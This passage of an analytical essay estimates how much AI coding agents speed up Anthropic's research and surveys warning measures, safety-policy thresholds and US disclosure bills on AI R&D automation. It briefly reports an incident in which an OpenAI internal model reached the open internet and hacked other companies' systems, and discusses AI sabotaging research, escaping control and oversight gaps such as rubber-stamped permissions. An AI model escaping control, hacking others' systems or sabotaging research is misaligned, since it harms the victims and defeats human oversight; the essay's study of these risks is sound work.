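The share of time spent on code matters far more than the elasticity. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if coding took up 30 percent of the week before AI, and 4.29 if it took up 70 percent. The uplift exceeds 2 when the share is above one third, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but uses 50 percent throughout the note.

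AI probably also speeds up some code more than other code. Kwa's more detailed model separates low-stakes from high-stakes code and assumes that the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of that for low-stakes code. It treats the two as complements, with an elasticity of 0.5. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between them, an eightfold increase in total code means that low-stakes code rose about twelvefold and high-stakes code about fourfold. Together they are worth 6.2 times as much as before, and the uplift is 2.49. The uplift would be 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take 90 percent of coding time, and 2.66 if it took 30 percent. A bigger gap between the two speed-ups would lower these figures.

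**Verbosity**, or longer code for the same function, could reduce the estimate further. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without it. Their finished pull requests added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in real code output, and the model with two types of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. But the trial used much older models, and some of the extra lines may have been useful additions.

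Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count by much more than a factor of two, because most of the increase came when AI was already writing most of the code, and Kwa's impression is that later models were not much wordier. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Even if the whole 2.5-fold increase were padding, the later growth would still be a real 3.2-fold increase, for an uplift of about 1.8. Kwa concedes that code may become bloated as researchers stop reading it, which would weaken this argument.

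Other code may do something new but hardly help the research. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If half of the new total were worth a tenth as much per line as ordinary code, eight times as much code would be worth 4.4 times the old output, and the uplift would be 2.1.

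Such code probably still has some value. If an agent does in one hour what would take 25 hours by hand, and the researcher thinks the result is worth that hour, the code is worth at least 4 percent as much as the same amount of ordinary code. The models above already assume that extra code becomes less valuable as its quantity grows, so Kwa thinks a further discount needs a specific reason.

A more sceptical post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes very low-value code easy to produce. A reader replied that developers at a good company remain responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the guess could be right only if the quality of merged code had fallen a long way. That objection is fair for production code, but well-written code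 can still be of little value.

Rush objects to Kwa's estimate on the grounds that AI code is verbose and much of it has little value. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa and Rush therefore disagree mainly about the quality of the code, which Anthropic could measure.

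Researchers may also spend too much time coding, perhaps because they enjoy working with agents. Suppose coding becomes six times as fast and researchers go from spending half their week on it to two thirds. Code output rises eightfold, but other work falls by a third. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the true uplift is 2.3 instead of 2.83, and it would have been 2.4 if they had kept coding to half the week. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to overproduce.

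Rush also questioned which people the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, and the eightfold increase is an average across them, not the increase for a typical researcher. Suppose half of the contributors are researchers whose output rose fourfold, and the other half are product engineers whose output rose twelvefold from the same starting point. The average would still be eight, but the researchers' uplift would be only 2. Kwa thinks a change in the mix of contributors is unlikely to matter much.

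Some omissions make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that AI makes only coding more productive. If AI makes other work even 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

### From researcher uplift to R&D speed-up

Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast do not make AI progress 2.83 times as fast, because they also need computing power for experiments. The *R&D speed-up* is the factor by which AI raises the pace of progress when this is taken into account. Kwa converts one into the other with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who sets it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

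pace of AI R&D = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up R&D by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the pace of R&D would take an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are guesses by Greenblatt, who also considers a labour exponent of either 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, with the rest going to computing power. The two values lead to very different conclusions.

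| Researcher uplift | Speed-up, labour exponent 0.3 | Speed-up, labour exponent 0.55 | Speed-up, labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.53 |
| 2.50 | 1.32 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 2.83 | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| 4.00 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 |
| Uplift needed to double the pace | 10.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Fixed exponents may also be the wrong form. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated that the two are highly substitutable in one of their models but highly complementary in the other, which allows for the growing scale of frontier experiments. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and labour's weight stayed at 0.55, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up R&D by a factor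 of only 1.55, and doubling the speed of R&D would require an uplift of 11.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to more computing power for training, which does not increase when researchers work faster. An R&D speed-up of 1.77 therefore raises the overall pace of AI progress by a factor of only about 1.5. Doubling that pace would take an uplift of about 5.3.

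Progress can be fast even if AI speeds up R&D only modestly, because computing power is growing too. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which by itself would make R&D 1.6 times faster each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, R&D would go about five times as fast. AI's help would account for only a factor of two, and the additional computing power would account for the rest.

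### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic estimates its research speed-up in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how it tested them. It does so because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. Only acceleration due to AI counts towards the threshold, not faster progress from hiring or more computing power.

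In the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated they were about 4 times as productive on average with AI as without it. The company estimated that this uplift raised the overall pace of progress by a factor below 2, and that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40. Anthropic did not publish its calculation. If the pace rises with a fixed power of uplift, a doubling at 40 implies an exponent of about 0.19, and an uplift of 4 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

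Greenblatt is very sceptical of the claim that a doubling would require an uplift of 40. An uplift of 40 would make AI progress more than five times as fast under Greenblatt's own exponents and the allowance for training runs. Greenblatt also doubts that the uplift was 4, and the best guess, made with low confidence, was about 1.55 across all work and 1.75 for research engineering. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is well above both, even though it counts only help with code.

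The April card also reported that Anthropic's models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmarks, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the identifiable gains came from human research. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support in public.

Anthropic also argued that any AI help behind those gains must have come from earlier models, not Mythos Preview. Greenblatt replied that this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

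In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that AI's help was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of progress. (Kwa attributes this quote to the April card.) AI helped mainly with carrying out engineering work, not with research judgement. Anthropic reasoned that if AI had started a self-reinforcing acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was, but it was above by a similar amount. The card for Claude Opus 5, a later model, also reported no dramatic acceleration from Anthropic's use of AI.

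Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, still found no sustained doubling, but with less confidence. It mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration" and warned that the company's indicators lag, so a very recent change would be hard to detect. In comments included in the card, METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their uplift in April, although it expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers more than Mythos Preview had.

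The September card also says that using AI has been a key factor in *maintaining* the current rate of progress. Suppose research has become harder and, without AI, its pace would have fallen from 1 to 0.6. If AI keeps the pace at 1, the R&D speed-up is 1.67, but a chart of progress over time would show no acceleration. Kwa's calculation compares research with AI to research without it, whereas a trend line compares this year with earlier years. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up is small.

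Kwa's result is compatible with Anthropic's statements, since an uplift of 2.83 and an R&D speed-up of 1.77 can both be true. METR's October assessment of Anthropic reached a similar figure from different evidence. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the rate would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7. Both figures are uncertain enough that they may agree by chance.

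### Data that would narrow the range

Anthropic and other AI companies could replace several of these assumptions with measurements from their own records:

- **Time spent on code**, before coding agents and now. The earlier share determines the exponent in Kwa's formula. The current share indicates the elasticity, since 17 percent would suggest about 0.5 and 83 percent about 2.
- **Code output by role**, with researchers separate from product engineers and medians alongside averages.
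- **Length for the same function.** A company could have a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code while keeping the functions intact, then compare how much of each sample remains.
- **The mix of code**, including how much is high-stakes, how much faster AI makes each type, and how much of the new code anyone uses a few months later.
- **The effect of computing power**, estimated by comparing the progress of similar projects that received different amounts.

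The pre-AI time share is probably the most valuable of these, because raising it from 30 to 70 percent more than doubles the estimated uplift. It may also be the hardest to recover, since few companies will have logged their researchers' hours in 2024. Old calendars and records of code changes could give a rough estimate.

Better surveys would provide a separate check. The staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report had a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR found that the company had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. Greenblatt asks companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Greenblatt would also prefer to hear from employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means than from a representative sample. The wording matters because "four times as productive" could mean that everyone works four times as fast or that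 the company has four times as many staff, which Greenblatt considers much less useful. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, although people would have chosen different tasks without it.

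## Could these measures warn that AI is automating AI research?

Estimates of researcher uplift describe the last few months. Companies and governments would also like to know if AI is about to take over most AI research. To be useful as a warning, a measure has to change early enough for people to act, and it should rarely give false alarms.

Both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a company needs six months of results to confirm that AI progress has doubled in pace, and then three months to strengthen its security. In those nine months, its models will advance as far as they used to in 18. False alarms also become more common as a company tracks more measures. If each of ten unrelated measures gives a false alarm in 5 percent of quarters, at least one will do so in about 40 percent of quarters. Responding only when at least three raise an alarm in the same quarter would reduce this to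 about 1 percent. But a bigger computing budget can push up several measures of AI research at once, so this rule would prevent fewer false alarms in practice.

### Why people want a warning

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on AI R&D automation for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), gives two main reasons for concern. As AI does more of the research, people will probably understand and control less of it. Faster progress would also leave companies, governments and the public less time to notice dangerous capabilities and respond. In the most extreme scenario, each improvement in AI speeds up the next in secret inside a company, until the resulting systems start to operate outside it. Participants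 disagreed about how likely this is, but most agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

There are also reasons for doubt. AI may automate only the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and the remaining tasks would then limit the pace of progress. People may keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Even if AI automates everything, progress could level off because each improvement takes more effort than the last. And an AI system that is excellent at AI research might still need a lot of real-world data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing, which would give governments time to act.

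Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not settle the disagreement. In their example, when AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software that connects the model to the computer. Likewise, one side can treat rapid automation as the start of an acceleration, and the other can say that AI has done only the easy part. A measure is more informative if both sides say beforehand what they expect it to show. One candidate measure from the workshop is whether researchers keep finding new tasks that only people can do.

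### Measures of how the research is done

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research, concern human oversight. The table lists the metrics most directly related to how far automation has gone.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Timing | Main false signal |
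|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | AI completes harder tasks | Leading | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Trials of people, AI and both together | People add little to what AI does alone | Leading | The chosen tasks suit AI working alone |
| Permission lists | AI may take major actions without approval | Mostly leading | Written rules differ from practice |
| Staff surveys | Staff report larger gains | Roughly current | Enthusiasm for a new tool |
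| Researchers' time | More time directing and checking AI | Lagging | The company's priorities change |
| Uses of computing power | More goes to the company's own agents | Lagging | Demand from customers falls |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Computing takes a larger share | Lagging | Bigger training runs or dearer chips |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers | Lagging | Funding cuts or a change of strategy |

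**Tests** can give early warning because AI must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, which AI must reach to fully automate research. They suggest using the speed at which AI climbs the lower rungs to estimate roughly when it might reach the top. But a benchmark stops being useful when models get nearly everything right, and according to Chan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that point on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

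**Trials** can show whether people still contribute anything. Suppose AI alone solves 60 percent of a set of research tasks, and AI with a researcher solves 75 percent. A year later, the figures are 80 and 82 percent. The researcher now adds 2 points instead of 15, which matters more than the 20-point rise in the score for AI alone. Such trials are expensive, and their results are hard to compare between years because the participants have different skills.

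**Permission lists** record which actions AI systems may take, such as changing production code or launching a training run, and what human approval each action needs. A company normally has to grant permission before its AI systems can act, so a change in the list could come months before any change in spending. But the list would stay the same if a manager gave up control in practice by approving every request without reading it.

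**Surveys** can ask how much AI tools will speed up progress over the next six months, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But they can miss automation that has already happened. A researcher whose agents now monitor every training run may no longer think of monitoring as part of the job, and so may leave out the hours saved.

**Time-tracking** software, possibly with AI, would classify what researchers do on their screens. It would distinguish writing code from instructing agents and reviewing their output, but it could not record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the way home.

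**Headcount** may be the slowest measure to show the change. Toner and colleagues point out that a company could sideline its researchers before it changes whom it hires or fires. Headcount could even rise shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable when the few tasks that only they can do limit the pace of everything else.

### Capital share and the uses of computing power

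The capital share of R&D spending is the easiest of these measures to calculate from a company's accounts:

capital share = (computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100.

The total includes labour, computing and all other research costs. The capital share counts the cost of running AI for staff and, unlike the AI cost share, the cost of computing power used for training and experiments.

A hypothetical AI company spends $2 billion a year on R&D. Of this, $1.4 billion goes on computing, including $100 million to run its own research agents, and $600 million goes on staff and everything else. The table shows how four possible changes would affect its figures.

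| Change | Capital share | Agents' share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 7% |
| Agents use four times as much computing power | 74% | 24% |
| Training and experiments use twice as much | 82% | 4% |
| The price of all computing falls by 30% | 62% | 7% |

The capital share rises three times as much when the company trains bigger models as when it makes much heavier use of agents. If both happened in a year of falling prices, the share might not change. Agents' share of computing distinguishes these cases better, and Chan and colleagues recommend using the two measures together. They also suggest comparing the computing power a company's own agents use with the amount customers use, since both would rise if the company were simply growing.

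### The last few percent

The central difficulty with all these measures is that the most important changes may be the hardest to see. Suppose AI automates a share *p* of research work, counted by the time it used to take people. If the automated tasks now take no time and people cannot skip the rest, Amdahl's law becomes

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*).

| Share automated | Speed-up of researchers' work | R&D speed-up with the same computing power |
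|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 12.6 |

The last column uses Greenblatt's rough exponent of 0.55 for research labour.

Raising the share of research work that AI has automated from 50 to 51 percent makes the work only 2 percent faster, but raising it from 98 to 99 percent doubles its speed. Small measurement errors therefore matter a great deal when the share is high. If a company estimates that the share is 97 percent, with a margin of error of 2 points, AI could be speeding up the work by anywhere from 20 to 100 times. Chan and colleagues give the example of research in which AI does almost everything except choose the overall direction. Automating that choice could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

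Time tracking would show almost no change if automation rose from 90 to 99 percent. Researchers would move from the remaining tenth of the original tasks to the remaining hundredth, but the software would still record a full week of work that AI cannot do. A better measure would be the hours of human work in each finished project. A project that used to take 100 hours would take 10 hours at 90 percent automation and one hour at 99 percent, a tenfold drop that a company could hardly overlook. This comparison requires similar projects, though, and researchers with better tools tend to attempt harder ones.

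The formula also leaves out the new work of directing agents and checking their results. If AI automates 90 of a project's 100 hours but this work adds 20, the project takes 30 hours and the speed-up is 3.3 instead of 10.

### Is AI progress getting faster?

Measures of results avoid part of this problem. If one human task holds up the research, models also improve more slowly, so a measure of how fast they improve already reflects the bottleneck.

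The usual measure is an index of capabilities. Epoch AI's index uses a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that the method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. It comes from research on school examinations. In its standard form, a model with ability *a* gets an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *d* of

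score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*))),

where *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *s* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and one more unit of ability raises this to 73 percent. But for a model that is already four units above the difficulty, another unit raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. Without new and harder benchmarks, the index could easily miss an acceleration among the strongest models.

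Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. METR used this version to estimate that the pace since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other developers' models. This difference might also reflect Anthropic tuning its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

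Public models alone gave a less clear picture, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that they could show just one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself.) Unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Epoch AI's own index has since moved in the same direction. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra.

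A single model above the trend cannot show whether the pace has changed for good. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds 10 extra points. The index rises by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the normal rate, and by 15 the next. Until later models are measured, the jump looks the same as the start of a lasting acceleration. Outsiders have to wait longer than the company does, because they see each model only when it is released.

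Pretraining loss could give an earlier signal than benchmarks because it is available before a model goes through reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss would be a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

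### Why faster progress need not be due to AI

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because better algorithms get more out of each unit of it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each triples in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean making two years of progress in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold. A company could do this without any help from AI if it increased training compute 27-fold and its researchers kept tripling efficiency each year.

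Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. That leaves algorithms, which were already improving quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the training compute a year later. Kaplan wrote in December that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

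Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement that extra computing power does not explain, much as economists estimate total factor productivity. If effective compute grows 18-fold and outsiders believe that training compute tripled, they will conclude that algorithms improved sixfold. If training compute did not grow, algorithms actually improved 18-fold. Even a correct residual includes gains from the ideas of a larger research staff, better data and more experiments, as well as any help from AI.

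Extra computing power can also make old ideas look like new progress. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale of training, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computing power. A company that trained larger models would therefore measure a gain in efficiency even if nobody had invented anything.

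Measures of inputs can show whether researchers have sped up enough to explain the results. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much researchers would have to speed up for the pace of progress to double. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means a total gain of 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must go three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so researchers would need an uplift of 3², or 9. Allowing for a range of assumptions gives 4 to 9. Cotra then very tentatively raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

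Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits, but Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 is too low to fit. By the same method, an uplift of 2.5 would make algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's figure covered coding agents alone, and AI may have helped much more by October. The trend may also overstate the acceleration, or people may have caused more of it than METR thinks.

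The capability trend has been a slow warning. METR measured an acceleration that began in October 2025. Anthropic reported a steeper trend the following April but credited human research, and METR published its estimate that AI was the main cause 13 months after the acceleration began. METR also thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025 than they do now, so Anthropic's explanation may have been partly right at the time. Forecasters also underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

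### Could anyone tell that a threshold had been crossed?

Some AI companies have written thresholds for AI R&D automation into their safety frameworks. Anthropic's current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

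The earlier rate means both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers found it unclear.

Chan and colleagues describe two other companies' 2025 frameworks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

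It would be hard to confirm in advance that AI could replace every researcher. Tests can show that AI does particular tasks well, but a company would learn whether AI could run the whole research programme only by letting it try. Anthropic's other condition is more useful as a warning, because progress could speed up a great deal before AI could replace every researcher. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

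Current measurements are not precise enough to show whether the doubling condition has been met. An estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with a rate clearly below the threshold or well above it. The choice of baseline could also determine whether the condition is met. If AI help had already made progress 10 percent faster during METR's baseline period, the recent pace would be 2.1 times the rate without AI.

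As a result, people looking at similar evidence have reached different conclusions. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below two, but Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic has since told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

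OpenAI's threshold has no comparable number, and its 2024 baseline is hard to recreate now that researchers are used to newer tools. Google DeepMind would first have to decide how much acceleration counts as significant.

Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A trigger at 1.5 times the old pace, whatever the cause, would have gone off by April, when Anthropic's lowest estimate was 1.86. By the company's account at the time, that would have been a false alarm about automation, but it would also have given Anthropic seven more months to prepare before METR concluded that AI was probably the main cause.

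## How do the proposed disclosure standards compare?

Most figures on how much AI contributes to a company's work come from the company itself, which also decides what to count. Several proposals would change that. They differ in who reports which quantity to whom, who checks it, and whether the law requires reporting. The US rules now in force cover false claims and safety risks, but none requires a company to report what share of its output or research comes from AI.

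### Rules and proposals for companies in general

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It also bans false and misleading statements to investors, including investors in private companies. Neither rule mentions AI, but the ban has led to cases over exaggerated AI claims.

In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its AI system for taking drive-through orders. The company had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors did the work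 and the automation rate was effectively zero.

Both cases concern claims that would be false under almost any definition. A claim that relies on a flattering definition is harder to challenge. If the report firm told investors that AI produces 90 percent of its reports, it could cite the 90 drafts, although it would lose only 40 reports without the AI. Most of what executives say about AI productivity on earnings calls is forecasts. These are even harder to challenge, because US law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings.

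In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee called for more consistent AI disclosure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would have to define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report material uses of AI in their operations and consumer products. A draft quoted in TheCorporateCounsel.net's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) would put these disclosures in existing sections of company filings, such as the description of the business and management's discussion of results. Companies would still report only what is material, according to freewritings.law.

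The SEC Investor Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour of the proposal, two against and two abstentions. The vote does not bind the SEC, whose chairman, Paul Atkins, opposed the proposal at the same meeting. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that he argued existing rules already require companies to disclose material AI information. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* concludes from Atkins's remarks that the SEC is not ready to issue AI-specific rules.

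The committee's plan would not produce comparable numbers, because each company would choose its own definition. Publishing the definitions would still help, because investors could see when one company counts lines of code and another counts pull requests.

Congress has paid more attention to jobs. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off or hired, and how many vacancies they left unfilled, substantially because of AI.

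A count of layoffs due to AI depends on how many workers the company would have laid off without it. Suppose a company introduces an AI support system and loses a large customer in the same quarter, then lays off 50 support workers. It could defend almost any figure from 0 to 50 as the number due to AI. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag expects these self-assessments to become less reliable the longer a firm uses AI, because the firm makes other investments around it and can no longer separate their effects. The self-assessments may be useful for only a few years.

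Goldschlag's essay, which the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, published in June 2026, makes eleven recommendations for better official statistics. The main ones for measuring firms' use of AI are:

- Ask about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey, which covers at least 300,000 businesses but has included AI questions only in some years.
- Ask employers in the monthly survey of job openings whether they use AI, and possibly how many hires and departures were due to it.
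- Link firms' survey answers to payroll records, to compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring elsewhere.
- Have AI developers share information on their business customers with the statistical agencies, under the agencies' privacy rules.

Matching customer records to official data would reduce reliance on firms' own reports, but it would still miss AI embedded in other suppliers' products. Official surveys are also slow. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey is set to ask about spending on AI technologies in its 2025 wave, but by mid-2026 the bureau had published results only for 2023.

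### What AI developers must report now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. The law does not require an outside audit.

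In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank Institute for Progress point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to automated research. They say neither law would have made OpenAI disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect employees who report a catastrophic danger, so it could help reveal some information that a company would rather keep private.

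In January 2024 the federal government used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to collect information privately from frontier AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting requirement that September but never finalised it.

### Bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create a federal version of California's quarterly report. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. They would have to send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models at least every three months, unless the government agreed to another schedule.

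That summary need not include any measure of AI R&D automation. The bill defines catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could do, such as injuring or killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the harm by helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company that used AI to double the pace of its research would have to mention the speed-up only if it thought this raised one of these risks.

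The computing threshold could also exclude important models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but it allows the government only to raise the threshold, not to lower it. As algorithms improve, increasingly capable models could fall below the threshold.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would prevent states from imposing new obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. It cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples of laws this provision targets. States could then no longer fill the gap on automated research through rules in those areas.

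The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August, deals directly with automated research. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

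The bill would change the agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing centre, evaluates models before release. Each agreement would have to let evaluators request information on how much AI helped develop the model. The bill's examples are a metric the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much AI work went ahead without human review, and the method behind that estimate. Evaluators would also have to test whether the model can do AI research on its own.

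This would give the government more information than it has now, but developers could each use a different measure. One could report AI's share of its code, and another the number of hours its agents ran. MeriTalk reports that, according to Harrigan's office, participation in federal testing would remain voluntary. A developer that disliked the new terms could withdraw, and the government would then lose the test results as well.

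Fist and colleagues describe a third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026. It would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This could give an early alert, but a report triggered by a model's capability would not show how much of the research AI was already doing.

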